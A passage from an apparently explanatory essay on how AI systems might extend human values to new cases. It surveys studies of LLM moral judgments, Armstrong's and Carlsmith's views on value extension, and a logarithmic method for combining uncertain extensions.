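*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared five newer frontier models' answers to 100 scenarios with and without extended reasoning. Twenty of the scenarios are paraphrase pairs, which test whether a model's verdict stays the same when only the wording changes. The prisoner example tests whether the verdict changes when it should, and a model could pass one test and fail the other. The researcher wrote all the scenarios and left human labels to later work, so the comparison can show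 whether reasoning changes a model's verdicts but not whether it brings them closer to people's.

Models can also learn to extend a moral theory that someone has chosen for them. *MoralReason* (2025) started with 680 ambiguous scenarios and added reasoning based on utilitarianism (which judges actions by their consequences), deontology (which judges them by duties) and virtue ethics. After training, models applied the chosen theory much better to scenarios they had not seen, with normalised alignment scores rising by 0.757 for utilitarianism and 0.450 for deontology. These results are encouraging for the ability to extend a value consistently, but they don't help anyone choose between the two theories, because the same method can train a model to follow either one.

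None of the three studies had people think carefully about a case that was new to them and then compared their conclusions with a model's. That would test more directly whether models extend values as people would, but it would still measure only models' judgments about what is right, not what they do when they have a task to finish.

### Whether there is one extension to find

Armstrong doesn't believe that human values have a true essence for an AI to discover. In the AXRP interview, he describes legal equality as something people constructed from many inconsistent feelings about fairness. If they started again from the same feelings, they might arrive at a different principle that worked just as well. Carlsmith thinks people may also differ in how they extend their values, even after careful reflection. Two people who agree about every familiar case of cruelty could then disagree about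 using pigs in medical experiments, without either having made a mistake.

A system can sometimes avoid choosing a single extension. Suppose it gives a probability of 60% to one extension of "a good life", which favours liberty, and 40% to another, which favours freedom from pain. It has to divide its resources between them, with a share x for liberty. If it maximises

0.6x + 0.4(1 − x),

it gives everything to liberty. Armstrong suggests adding logarithms instead, so that each further gain counts for less. The system then maximises

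0.6 ln x + 0.4 ln(1 − x),

which is highest when x is 0.6, and both extensions get a substantial share.

Combining extensions works badly when one treats as good exactly what the other treats as bad. In an interview with Armstrong, Daniel Filan gave an example similar to "grue". Someone might always want a high bank balance, or might want a high balance only until the list of Bitcoin transactions reaches a certain length and a low one after that. No compromise is good under both. Armstrong replied that a system should ignore such reversals unless something relevant has changed or the person's behaviour hints at one. That is sensible, but deciding what is relevant takes human judgement, so the system needs a good prior before it can combine extensions safely. Armstrong calls the method a placeholder.

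People also agree more about how to behave in a particular role than about fundamental ethics. Armstrong argues that an assistant mostly needs widely shared rules, such as not deceiving people and asking when unsure. Carlsmith adds that lying about one's motives or killing people is easy to recognise as wrong. He also argues that unclear cases often matter less for the same reasons that make them unclear. For example, if a self-replicating pattern in a computer is barely alive, someone who values life has little reason to worry about it. Experiments on pigs are a harder case, because many people think the stakes are high and still disagree.

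When people disagree about something important, a system can choose an action that leaves the decision open. The robot could lock the diaries in a box until the children agree on what to do. They could still read or burn the diaries later, but they couldn't undo either choice.
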